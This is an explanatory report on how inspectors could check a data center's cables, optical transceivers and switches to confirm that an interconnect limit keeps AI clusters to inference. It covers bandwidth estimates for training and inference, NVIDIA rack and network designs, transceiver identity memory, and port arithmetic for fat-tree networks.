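# On-site inspection of data-center cabling, optical transceivers and switches to verify that AI clusters are used only for inference

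## What would a cabling inspection check, and why?

An AI data center holds thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, and a network that carries data among them. Operators use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a very large body of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question.

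Some proposed international agreements on AI would let a data center do inference but bar it from training large new models. That is hard to check because the same chips do both jobs, and companies and governments have strong reasons to keep outsiders away from their code, data and models. A rule about the network could get around this problem by dividing the data center into pods, which are groups of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything outside. An interconnect limit would cap how much data per second may cross the pod boundary, the line around a pod that every cable leaving it must cross. In a cabling inspection, people would go on site to count and trace the cables, the optical modules at their ends and the switches, looking for any path across a pod boundary that is faster than the rule allows.

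The inspector would start from a declaration, in which the data center's operator states what equipment is on site and which parts connect to which (much of the literature calls the operator the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier"). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and splits verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centers. A cabling inspection helps with the first task. It helps with the second only inside a known site, where it might reveal a link or rack that the declaration left out. There is no known published account of such an inspection, so for now the case for it rests on how AI traffic behaves and how people build networks.

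### What the chips send one another

A large training run uses many copies of the same model. Each copy processes a different share of the data and computes a gradient for each parameter. The gradient is a number that shows which way to adjust the parameter and how strongly. Before the next step, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustments and stay identical. Engineers call this data parallelism. Each parameter has one gradient, so at every step, typically every few seconds, each copy sends and receives about as much data as the model itself occupies.

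Inference needs nothing like this. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token's position in that vocabulary fits in about two bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) explain in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the inputs and outputs of one copy of the model do not depend on any other copy. An operator can therefore isolate the copies from one another and still serve users.

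A large model does not fit on one chip, so the operator spreads each copy over dozens or even a few hundred chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to each other during both training and inference. The rule therefore applies to pods of chips rather than isolating every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the best models of that year needed around ten chips just to fit in memory, and that inference probably becomes more efficient with larger groups, perhaps around 128 chips. A pod has to be big enough for efficient inference but not much bigger, since a very large pod could train a substantial model without sending anything across its boundary.

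### A worked example

Scher and Thiergart quantify the difference using Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 405B, and pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta used groups of that size for most of the model's main training.

They first estimate the bandwidth needed for training. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients for 405 billion parameters is about 812 GB by their rounding. They use 6.2 seconds as the time the cluster takes to process one batch of data, after which every pod must send a full set and receive one. Dividing 812 GB by 6.2 seconds gives about 131 GB per second in each direction for each pod.

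The inference estimate is based on how fast Llama reads prompts, which gives the higher traffic because Llama reads several times faster than it writes answers. Meta reported about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, which scales to 40,000 on a pod of 128. The vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each token takes 17 bits and the pod's traffic is about 85 KB per second. A cross-check based on how fast a pod consumes tokens during training gives 45 KB per second. Gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens, based on the higher figure.

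An operator who meant to cheat would not train in the textbook way, but could use low-communication methods, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Scher and Thiergart allow for this by assuming updates 100 times smaller, sent 100 times less often. That is 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second, which narrows the gap between inference and training traffic to about 150-fold. The limit has to fall within that gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megabit per second each way, or 125 KB per second, which is about 1.5 times what the tokens need and roughly a hundredth of what the low-communication run needs. Under that limit, a run that would have taken three months would take about 25 years.

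Developers can also divide training by pipeline parallelism instead of data parallelism. Each pod then holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the pod that holds the next ones. This needs far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that it still needs at least 1,000 times as much as token traffic. For a hypothetical model spread over 128 pods, with the data passed between layers kept deliberately small, they calculate that their limit of 1 Mb/s would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression and other techniques improved that a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's was.

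Scher and Thiergart offer all of this as an illustration. Their figures date from 2024, rest on public data about one model, and are extrapolated to 128 chips from a test on 16. The token estimate is the most outdated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on a node of 72 newer chips, and get roughly 100 billion bytes per second for training and about 1 million for inference. The gap is still around 100,000-fold, so the principle holds. But their more exact inference figure, 1.4 million bytes per second, is eleven times Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit. To serve at full speed under that limit, an operator would have to compress tokens heavily, which Scher and Thiergart think is possible, perhaps to less than one bit per token.

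Later proposals set higher limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider 1 to 10 Mb/s a reasonable default, and they chose a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) for their own small test cluster. Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, recommends 1 Gb/s for a pod of 72 chips in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, largely because prompts full of images could need 30 to 60 MB/s. The table compares these limits with the Llama example and a single unrestricted 400 Gb/s port.

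| Limit, each direction | Compared with token traffic (85 KB/s) | Effect on the low-communication run (13.1 MB/s) | Time to move 812 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 1.5 times | about 100 times slower | 75 days |
| 8 Mb/s | 12 times | about 13 times slower | 9 days |
| 1 Gb/s | 1,500 times | none | 1.8 hours |
| 400 Gb/s | 590,000 times | none | 16 seconds |

The third row may show a failure for a model of Llama's size, but Lucid Computing aims to stop the training of a new model about ten times larger than today's largest. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, and a pod sized to serve current models could hold only a small fraction of what such a run requires. The run would have to split each copy of the model across many pods and send its heaviest traffic between them. Lucid Computing estimates that its full design, which also sends users' requests to pods at random,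 would make this at least 350 times less efficient. Its threat model excludes models small enough to train within one pod. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to decide which training they want to stop before an inspector could know which links are forbidden.

### From the fixed set to limits an operator can retrofit

The idea began as a feature of the chips themselves. Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that the research institute RAND published in January 2024. According to the abstract page copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they were looking for technical features that might exempt certain advanced chips from US export controls. A buyer who could not join the chips into a supercomputer would be less of a worry. A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance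 of Artificial Intelligence* described much the same arrangement, with unrestricted bandwidth within a pre-authorized group of chips and drastically limited communication outside it. It also warned that the limits could hamper work they were not meant to restrict.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set would work. Each chip in the pod is authorized to connect only to the others in it. A root of trust, a secure hardware component on which the other checks depend, confirms the connections. The chips test for changes, and if someone adds a chip or alters the firmware, the system disables the chips. The paper also describes a looser version with an adjustable cap. In that version, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and a regulator can raise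 or lower the number of permitted partners.

Both versions need chips with the right features built in, so neither covers chips already in use. Repairs are another difficulty, because chips and network parts in a large cluster fail often enough that operators have to keep replacing them. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely admit replacements to a fixed set as an open question. They also point out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them, so data from a single component may not reveal the size of the cluster. Management software can show the operator the whole layout, but it is unclear whether anyone could make that software tamper-resistant enough. An inspector who follows the cables from end to end would have independent evidence of the layout.

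Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the networking equipment around the chip instead of in the chip itself. Their version works on existing chips, and they judge it feasible in under two years. Inspectors have to enter the building, but they don't need to see the operator's algorithms, model weights or data. The parties could also tighten the limit as training methods improve, or relax it if large training runs came to seem safe.

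A wiring limit is easy to reverse. A government that left the agreement could re-cable its data centers, and an operator could try to do the same secretly between visits, so Scher and Thiergart pair the limit with random repeat inspections and security cameras. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) forecasts that fixed-set rules such as this limit would bring modest near-term benefits, which would decline rapidly as distributed training becomes more efficient.

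### Three physical forms of the rule

An inspector cannot see a numerical interconnect limit by looking at a rack, so what they can see depends on how the parties implement the limit in hardware. The parties could ban data cables across the pod boundary, allow only slow ports there, or install a throttling device at the crossing with a switch whose position is visible.

Choosing among these is harder because the operator has to send the model's weights across as well as tokens, both at the start and whenever a new version replaces the old one. Llama's weights take up about 812 GB, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that loading them at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. One uncompressed exchange of gradients would take just as long, because the gradients are the same size as the weights. A speed limit alone therefore cannot block the exchange while allowing the loading. The rule also has to depend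 on something else, such as the transfer's timing, direction or contents.

#### No data cable across the boundary

A workable ban would cover every cable that joins one pod to another but leave one declared connection for users' requests, since a pod with no data cables couldn't receive prompts. Many AI data centers already have two networks, a "back-end" network for fast traffic among servers and a "front-end" network for prompts, responses and files. One proposal is to physically remove the back-end network. It has come up in discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through action by the US and Chinese governments. The front-end network would still need a bandwidth cap, since it too can be fast enough to carry gradients.

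An inspector would not need to establish a cable's speed or what it was carrying, because a single cable in the wrong place is a violation. The inspector would check the edge of each pod for cables that the declaration does not list, and the remaining switches for ports that lead to more than one pod. The search would have to be thorough, because a violation could involve only a few cables. In the Llama example, 131 GB per second is a little over 1,000 Gb/s, so three 400 Gb/s cables could carry all of a pod's gradient traffic without compression. One ordinary 1 Gb/s cable could carry the traffic of the low-communication version with capacity to spare.

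Loading could take place during a supervised visit, with someone plugging in a fast cable and removing it afterward. Scher and Thiergart think plugging and unplugging cables would work, though perhaps not as a long-term arrangement. In a hall with hundreds of pods, it would take a lot of labor, and someone could leave a cable behind after any loading session.

#### Only slow ports across the boundary

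The hardware limits how fast data can cross the boundary. If every port there tops out at 1 Gb/s, ten ports can together carry at most 10 Gb/s. The inspector would therefore count the ports and check the model numbers of the ports and modules against the manufacturer's specifications. A faster port that the operator has set to a low speed in software should not count as slow, because the operator could change the setting as soon as the inspector leaves.

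This form suits a limit like Lucid Computing's, under which a model of Llama's size loads in less than two hours and nobody needs a special fast path. It does not suit Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s. They observe that standard Ethernet connections typically run at 1 Gb/s or more, at least a thousand times that limit, so a pod with only ordinary slow ports would still break the rule.

#### A throttling device with a visible switch

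Scher and Thiergart favor the third form, in which all traffic between the pod and the outside passes through a device with two speed settings, for instance 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. A visitor or a security camera can read the setting from a physical switch. The device stays on the slow setting during normal service. At agreed times, perhaps once every 48 hours, the operator may switch it to fast and load a model. Lucid Computing also puts a throttling device at each pod's outside connection, but with one cap on the average rate and no fast setting.

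The fast periods need their own rules because the Llama weights would load in about 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s, while an hour at that speed would let through 180 TB, enough for more than 200 full gradient exchanges. Even a short fast period every 48 hours would let pods exchange one complete update. At 6.2 seconds a step, each pod would train alone for almost 28,000 steps between exchanges, while the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500. Copies that drift for so long probably could not be combined into a good model, but nobody appears to have tested this at scale.

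Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest ways to narrow the opening. Loading a model sends data only into the pod, whereas training also has to send updates out, so a device that opened only inward would let the weights in and keep the updates from leaving quickly. Alternatively, the weights could go first to a server that the inspector trusts, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on.

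With this form, the inspector must establish three things at each pod. First, the switch must be in the declared position, and camera footage should show that it moved only at the agreed times. Second, the device must be genuine, and its slow setting must actually be slow. Confirming this would require a test, or control over how the device was made and delivered, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at the case. Third, every cable leaving the pod must run through the device, because the throttle does not slow traffic on a cable that bypasses it.

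## What are the physical parts of an AI cluster's network, and how are they identified?

To find a cable that bypasses a throttle or joins two pods, an inspector has to know what the ordinary equipment looks like. NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, publishes design guides for whole clusters, so its equipment is the easiest to describe. Other companies' parts have different names and shapes, but the data takes much the same path.

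### From the chip to the spine switch

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized rack that joins 72 AI chips. According to NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, it has nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, which are flat servers that slide into the rack like drawers. Each compute tray holds four AI chips and four 800 Gb/s network cards. Data going to another rack travels from a chip across the tray to a network card, which prepares it for the network.

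The network card's socket, called a cage, is on an exposed face of the tray and holds a transceiver, which turns electrical signals into light and back. A transceiver is a metal-cased module about as long as a finger, with electrical contacts at one end and fiber sockets at the other. The usual type in fast AI networks is the OSFP, which NVIDIA makes in two main shapes. One has cooling fins on top and goes into air-cooled switches. The other has a flat top and goes into network cards, where the cage cools it. The two are not interchangeable, so fins are a good sign that a module belongs in a switch. Many switch modules are "twin-port", with two fiber sockets that serve separate links, so a switch can have half as many modules as links.

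A fiber cable may run straight from this transceiver to the one in the switch. NVIDIA describes that as standard practice for AI systems, but says newer and larger systems are adopting patch panels. A patch panel is a passive board of sockets that connects long fiber runs to short cables. With a panel near each end, one link consists of a short cable, a long run and another short cable. The panels have no electronics for an inspector to query, and the front of a panel does not show where the fibers behind it go.

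The fiber ends at a leaf switch, a wide, flat box with rows of cages across its front. A leaf switch connects directly to servers. To reach a server on another leaf, data travels through a second transceiver and fiber to a spine switch, which connects the leaves to one another. The largest clusters add a third layer of switches above the spines.

An inspector can't always tell a leaf switch from a spine switch by looking at it. For clusters of the B300, a server with eight AI chips, NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies the same family of switches throughout the network that joins the chips. The cables plugged into a switch are better evidence of its role.

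Removing the spines from the B300 design might not be enough to enforce the rule. The design uses a rail-optimized layout, in which the same-numbered network ports on all servers in a group connect to the same leaf. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the B300 puts 72 servers in each group. A chip could reach any other chip in its group by passing data to the right chip inside its own server and then across one leaf. Even with every spine removed, the 576 chips in a group (72 servers of eight chips) could still exchange data quickly.

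### Five networks that may share switches

The path described so far belongs to the scale-out network, the switched, mostly optical network that joins servers and racks to one another. A hall usually has four more:

- The scale-up network is the very fast, mostly copper network that joins chips within a server or rack.
- The storage network connects servers to stored data and model files.
- The in-band management network carries users' access, software and ordinary administration.
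- The out-of-band management network gives administrators a separate way to control servers, switches and power equipment.

NVIDIA's figures for a GB300 compute tray show how differently these networks appear from the outside.

| Network | Data ports on one compute tray |
|---|---|
| Scale-up | none to see; the links are behind the tray |
| Scale-out | four at 800 Gb/s |
| Storage and in-band management | two at 200 Gb/s |
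| Out-of-band management | one at 1 Gb/s |

Some of these networks can share switches. *Network Fabrics*, NVIDIA's guide for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, puts storage and in-band management on the same Ethernet switches. The out-of-band network has its own small switches near the equipment, but these connect upward into the shared Ethernet switches, and software tags keep the traffic apart. In the B300 design, storage can have its own network, while in-band and out-of-band management share physical equipment. Cisco's design for the GB300 combines storage with management and keeps the out-of-band network separate. All three designs give the scale-out network its own switches.

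An operator can change software tags without touching a cable, so an inspector should treat any networks that share a switch as connected. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) finds no single standard layout for a cluster's networks. Cankaya argues that physical separation makes a verifier's job easier because it leaves fewer paths to cover and because a wire's location is more reliable evidence than the addresses in the traffic.

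Sources define "front-end" and "back-end" differently. NVIDIA treats storage as the main use of the front-end network, while Cankaya counts storage traffic as back-end. If an agreement banned the back-end network without defining it, the parties could disagree about which cables to remove.

The storage and management networks are slower than the others but still fast. Two 200 Gb/s ports on each of a rack's 18 trays total 900 GB per second, about seven times the rate at which each pod had to exchange gradients in the Llama example.

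Even the 1 Gb/s management port is fast enough for the low-communication run, but it serves a small control computer in the server, and it is unclear how fast model data could reach it from the AI chips. The switch that NVIDIA specifies for these ports is also a problem for a rule that permits only slow ports, because it has four 100 Gb/s ports in addition to 48 copper ports at 1 Gb/s.

### Copper and fiber

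A fast link divides its data among several parallel signals, called lanes. An 800 Gb/s connection in NVIDIA's newest networks has four lanes of 200 Gb/s each. Faster lanes shorten the distance that copper can cover, because at high frequencies the wires radiate the signal away like antennas.

Multimode fiber has a core 50 micrometers wide. Light takes many paths through it, so the pulses blur with distance. Single-mode fiber has a 9-micrometer core that keeps the light on one path, so it reaches much farther. NVIDIA gives current reaches for its own products, and its *LinkX Configuration Maps* (2023) gives the usual colors.

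| Medium | Reach at 100 Gb/s per lane | Reach at 200 Gb/s per lane | Usual appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | 3 m | under 0.7 m | black cable with metal plugs fixed to both ends |
| Active copper | 5 m | 2.5 to 3 m | the same, with electronics inside the plugs |
| Multimode fiber | 50 m | none listed | thin aqua cable |
| Single-mode fiber | 500 m to 2 km | 500 m to 2 km | thin yellow cable |

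At the newest speeds, copper can connect equipment only within a rack or between close neighbors, so a fast link between distant pods has to use fiber. Ordinary copper Ethernet cable could still carry the traffic of a low-communication training run, which needs very little bandwidth. Cisco's parts list includes copper connections at 1 and 10 Gb/s, and standard cable for these connections can run about 100 meters.

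Color is useful for a first sort of fiber cables, but it does not prove which type a cable is. NVIDIA warns in its cable-management advice that the color standards for fiber are not fully consistent. Two grades of multimode fiber with different reaches are both commonly aqua, and a manufacturer can make single-mode cable in any color a customer wants. The transceiver at the end of the cable is a better guide, because multimode and single-mode transceivers use different wavelengths and do not work with each other's fiber. NVIDIA usually puts a tan pull tab on its multimode transceivers.

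An inspector can learn something about how a link works from its connector, but little about its speed. A 500-meter module typically uses an MPO connector, a rectangular block with places for 12 fibers, of which four send, four receive and four are unused. A two-kilometer module combines four colors of laser light in each fiber, so it needs only one pair of fibers, which ends in a small double plug called an LC. Both kinds can carry 800 Gb/s, so an inspector who assumed that a thin, two-fiber cable was slow could miss a high-speed link.

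The fiber has no fixed speed either. NVIDIA tells customers that the single-mode cables from its 400 Gb/s generation also work with its 800 Gb/s equipment. An operator could therefore speed up a link declared as slow by changing the modules and devices at its ends, without pulling a new cable. An operator could also turn unused fiber left under a floor into a link by connecting equipment to its ends.

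An active optical cable has a transceiver permanently attached at each end, and passive and active copper cables also come as complete assemblies. Splitter cables have one connector at one end and two at the other. A declaration that listed only "cables" and "transceivers" would be ambiguous unless it specified how to count each of these cable types.

### Labels, part numbers and stored identities

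The most important label for tracing a link is the one the operator puts on the cable. NVIDIA recommends labels at both ends and along the run, with colored ties to indicate the endpoints. These help technicians find a failed link, and they would help an inspector move quickly through a hall. However, the labels are only the operator's claims about the network, and anyone with a label printer can change them. An inspector should therefore use a label only to find which socket to check at the far end.

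Manufacturers' part numbers are more informative, because they lead to a specification. In NVIDIA's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List*, MMS4A00-XM is a single-mode transceiver with two 800 Gb/s ports and a reach of 500 meters. The part number covers both a finned version for air-cooled switches and a flat-topped version for liquid-cooled switches. An inspector would want the longer stock number, because only that distinguishes the two, and would need to know that a flat top does not rule out use in a switch.

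Port speed is harder to establish from a part's exterior. The model number of a switch or network card indicates the maximum speed of each port, and the transceiver has its own maximum. The link can run no faster than the slower of the port and the transceiver.

Fast transceivers also contain a small memory, which the switch or network card reads when someone plugs the module in. Its layout follows OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024), a standard from an industry group for optical networking. The memory has fields for:

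- the vendor's name and company identifier
- the part number and revision
- the serial number
- the date of manufacture
- the type of connector and the laser or cable technology
- the length, if the cable is permanently attached.

OIF's *CMIS* (2025), an introduction to the standard, lists copper cables and co-packaged optics among the products that use it. An operator can therefore produce an inventory of a whole hall without removing any modules. An inspector can get this inventory with very little effort, but it has several weaknesses as evidence.

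The standard sets loose rules for the fields that identify a module. The vendor name may be a reseller's instead of the manufacturer's, and a part number or serial number field filled with zeros means that the number is unspecified. A one-byte checksum covers these fields and is the lowest eight bits of the sum of the bytes. It can catch accidental damage, but swapping two characters of a serial number leaves it unchanged, and a person who can rewrite the memory can also correct the checksum.

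Under the standard, the switch or card can read the identity fields but cannot write to them. Somebody with the right tools can still change them. Sellers of third-party transceivers commonly program the memory that holds these fields so that a particular brand of switch will accept their modules, and some sell customers a device for doing it themselves. The standard's optional passwords restrict access to custom features and don't prove who made the module.

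Reading the fields through the operator's own switch creates a further problem, because the operator controls the software that displays them. A portable reader would bypass the switch, but using it would require unplugging the module and interrupting the link. It would also still return whatever somebody had written into the module's memory.

OIF (2026) has started a project called Security for CMIS, which will specify authentication, encryption and integrity checks for the management connection between modules and their hosts. It is not yet clear whether these will give an outside inspector proof of a module's origin, and modules already in service probably won't gain them.

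For now, a serial number is best treated as a lead. Two modules with the same serial number, or a module whose printed label does not match its memory, would need an explanation. A serial number becomes much more useful if the manufacturer can confirm what it shipped under that number.

Testing the hardware gives stronger evidence, but it can only prove that a module is fast, not that it is slow. If a module carries 800 Gb/s on the inspector's test equipment, it is an 800 Gb/s module whatever its label says. If it carries only 1 Gb/s, it may be a slow module or a fast one with altered firmware. An operator under an interconnect limit has an incentive to make fast parts look slow, so after a slow result an inspector might have to open a few modules or compare them with samples bought independently.

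### Copper backplanes

Three newer designs leave fewer separate parts to count. The first, already used in the NVL72 rack, runs the scale-up links through factory-built assemblies of copper cable at the back of the rack. The trays connect to these assemblies as they slide in. Each of the 72 chips has 18 links, one to each of the 18 switch chips in the nine switch trays, for a total of 1,296 per rack. An inspector could not trace the individual links without taking the rack apart.

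This matters less than it might seem, because all those links are supposed to stay inside the pod. The rack makes a natural unit for the rule, and both Lucid Computing and Sarbakysh and Moskvin based their calculations on groups of 72 chips. The inspector could count whole racks and concentrate on what leaves them. The check would include the exposed faces of the switch trays, since a data port there could extend the scale-up network to a neighboring rack. (NVIDIA also uses the word "POD", for a building block of up to 1,152 chips. A block that size would contain 16 of these racks.)

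By late 2026 the design was well established. NVIDIA's guide for the GB200 version covers clusters of up to 9,216 chips, and Cisco sells equipment for GB300 clusters of up to 4,608. Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics* reports that the cloud company Lambda had GB300 NVL72 racks in production in June 2026.

### Co-packaged optics

In a switch with co-packaged optics, the parts that convert electrical signals to light sit beside the switch chip. Fiber plugs directly into the front of the switch, so that end of the link has no removable transceiver. NVIDIA expects its co-packaged switches to replace those that use plug-in modules. Network cards still use ordinary transceivers, so a link from a server to a co-packaged switch has one removable transceiver instead of two, and a link between two co-packaged switches has none.

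NVIDIA's first model, the Q3450-LD, has 144 ports at 800 Gb/s. Lockwood describes it as a liquid-cooled box with 144 MPO connectors and 18 laser modules, each of which supplies eight ports. NVIDIA's product page names a different connector, the MMC, so an inspector should check against a sample of the model. The switch does not accept copper cables, so an inspector does not need to look for them there.

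Unused ports are the harder problem. On an ordinary switch, an operator can visibly disable a port by removing its transceiver, because an empty cage cannot carry data. On a co-packaged switch, every port has built-in optics and needs only a fiber to carry data. The parties could seal the unused sockets. Removing laser modules might also work, since ports without a light source cannot send data, but it would disable ports in groups of eight.

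Deployment was at an early stage in late 2026. Lambda was among the first cloud companies to put the Q3450-LD into production, alongside its GB300 racks in June. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* covers the Ethernet version. LEDinside's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* is more cautious, citing the research firm TrendForce. It reports that NVIDIA was shipping the Ethernet version to select partners and Broadcom was making limited shipments of its own switch. TrendForce expected the supply of optical components and advanced packaging to limit growth. Most halls inspected in the near future would probably still be full of removable transceivers.

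### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch is the hardest of the three to trace cables through, because software can change, in a fraction of a second, which of its fibers are connected. An ordinary switch converts light to electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and sends it on. An optical circuit switch only redirects the light from one fiber to another, in many designs with tiny movable mirrors.

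An inspector who traces a fiber to an optical circuit switch can learn which other fibers it could be connected to, but not which one it will be connected to later. Reading the switch's current settings wouldn't show this either, because two pods that are separate during the visit could be joined afterward without moving a cable or leaving anything for a camera to record. The cautious approach is to treat every fiber on the same switch as connected to every other. In practice, this means keeping each switch within a single pod or fixing its settings so that the operator can't change them unnoticed.

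The device also does not usefully limit speed. Because it does not read the data, the same unit can usually pass 400 Gb/s or 1.6 Tb/s, depending on the transceivers at the far ends of the fibers. It contains no transceivers, so a count of transceivers and ordinary switches could miss it.

Google, the best-known user of optical circuit switches, has built them into clusters of its own AI chips, called TPUs, since the fourth generation of the chip. The switches connect thousands of chips and let Google route around failed equipment. Other manufacturers now sell similar devices, but it is unclear how many AI data centers outside Google were using them in late 2026. Cankaya considers using the switches to sample traffic for verification, and lists whether enough of them can be manufactured as an open question.

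## How many cables, transceivers and switches should a cluster have?

An inspector who knows how many chips a hall holds and how the operator has arranged its switches can estimate how much network equipment should be there, mostly by counting ports. Each of a cable's two ends occupies a port, and each switch model has a fixed number of ports. If the declared counts don't fit this arithmetic, the declaration contains a mistake or leaves something out. The counts below cover only the scale-out network unless stated otherwise.

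### The arithmetic of a fat-tree

Large AI clusters commonly use a fat-tree, a layered switch layout with enough capacity at each layer for all servers to communicate at full speed. This requires each leaf switch to have as many cables to the spine switches above it as to servers. A leaf switch with k ports therefore uses k/2 for servers and k/2 for spine switches.

In a full two-layer network, each leaf has k/2 upward cables, each going to a different spine, so there are k/2 spines. Each spine has k ports and connects once to every leaf, so there are k leaves. With k/2 server ports on each leaf, the network serves k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints (an endpoint is one network port on a server).

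A three-layer network consists of repeating blocks with a top layer of switches above them. Each block has k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches, and every leaf connects once to every middle switch. The block serves k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 endpoints and sends the same number of cables up to the top layer. Each top switch takes one cable from each block, so the network has k²/4 top switches and can have up to k blocks. With k blocks, it serves k × k²/4 = k³/4 endpoints. It has k² switches inside the blocks and k²/4 above them, or 5k²/4 in total.

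In a network of four-port switches, for example, each block has two leaf switches and two middle switches and serves four endpoints. Four blocks serve 16 endpoints with 16 switches, and four top switches bring the total to 20. The formulas give the same counts, with 4³/4 = 16 endpoints and 5 × 4²/4 = 20 switches.

| Layers | Endpoints | Switches | Switches per endpoint | Cables per endpoint | With 64-port switches |
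|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | k²/2 | 3k/2 | 3/k | 2 | 2,048 endpoints, 96 switches |
| Three | k³/4 | 5k²/4 | 5/k | 3 | 65,536 endpoints, 5,120 switches |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the same endpoint and switch counts for 64-port switches. Its table of "links" covers only cables between switches, so an inspector would have to add one cable per endpoint to count the connections to servers.

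Extra layers of switches are expensive. According to *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026), going from three layers to four takes 40% more switches per endpoint and 50% more cables between switches. An operator therefore has little reason to build a layer that its declared number of chips does not need. If an inspector finds three layers where two would do, the operator may be planning to expand or may have undeclared chips.

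### Rails and planes

The formulas give the number of cables but not which server connects to which leaf. In the simplest layout, all eight network ports on a server go to the same leaf. In a rail-optimized layout, they go to eight different leaves, one for each port number. Both layouts use the same number of cables, but a leaf in the rail-optimized layout has one cable from each of many servers instead of eight from each of a few. Some designs combine the two layouts. NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture*, a guide to Ethernet clusters of B300 servers, puts two rails on each leaf, so port 1 and port 5 of a server go to the same leaf.

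A multi-plane layout also changes the counts. The operator splits each chip's network connection into several slower ones and builds a separate network, or plane, for each. Every plane has its own leaves and spines. Splitting the connections also gives each switch more ports, so a switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can act as one with 512 ports at 100 Gb/s. Two layers can then serve 512²/2 = 131,072 chips, twice as many as three layers of the same switches could at full port speed.

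Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe this eight-plane design in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* and calculate that it needs two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches of a three-layer network. Both fractions follow from the table above, because the design has two layers of cable instead of three, and eight planes at 3/512 switches per chip come to 3/64 switches per chip instead of 5/64. OpenAI and Microsoft run multi-plane networks in their largest training clusters, so inspectors should expect to encounter such networks.

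Multiple planes complicate a pod rule because each plane is a complete path between chips. If an operator disconnected seven of the eight planes at the boundary of a 128-chip pod but missed the last one, the pod would still have 128 connections of 100 Gb/s, or 1,600 GB per second in total. That is about 12 times the rate at which each pod exchanged gradients in the Llama example. Each leaf switch also connects directly to 256 chips instead of 32.

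DeepSeek built a different multi-plane network, with one plane for each of the eight network cards in a server. No switch joins the planes, so data moves between them over the fast links inside a server. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with this layout and with an ordinary rail-optimized one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the speeds as 272.80 and 272.52 billion tokens per day, a difference within measurement error. So a group of servers whose rails meet only inside the servers can still train at full speed.

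### A parts list for 4,608 chips

NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the parts for a hall of 576 B300 servers, each with eight chips. The servers form eight rail-optimized blocks of 72, and each switch has 144 ports at 800 Gb/s. The table compares NVIDIA's figures with the quantities the ports require.

| Part | NVIDIA's figure | Port arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | 64 | 8 blocks × 8 rails = 64 |
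| Spine switches | 36 | at least 32 |
| Server-to-leaf cables | 4,608 | one per chip = 4,608 |
| Leaf-to-spine cables | 4,608 | 64 leaves × 72 = 4,608 |
| Transceivers in servers | 4,608 | one per chip = 4,608 |
| Twin-port transceivers in leaves, facing servers | 2,034 | 4,608 ÷ 2 = 2,304 |
| Twin-port transceivers between leaves and spines | 4,608 | 4,608 cables × 2 ends ÷ 2 = 4,608 |

Each leaf switch has 72 cables to servers and 72 to spine switches, which use all its ports. There are 36 spines, so each leaf can run two cables to every spine. Thirty-two spines would supply exactly the 4,608 ports needed, but a leaf's 72 cables would not divide evenly among them. The four extra spines leave 576 ports free, exactly enough for a ninth block of servers.

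The figure of 2,034 is almost certainly a misprint for 2,304, with two digits swapped. The leaves have 4,608 ports facing servers, and each twin-port transceiver fills two of them, so they need 2,304 transceivers. That brings the hall's total to 11,520, or 2.5 per chip. The printed figure would give a total of 11,250 and leave 540 server cables without a transceiver at the leaf end.

If an operator copied this list into its declaration, its hall would appear to have 270 transceivers too many, even if the operator had hidden nothing. Overstating the count by 270 would be worse, because the operator could then hide 270 undeclared modules. An inspector can find either error before the visit with a calculator.

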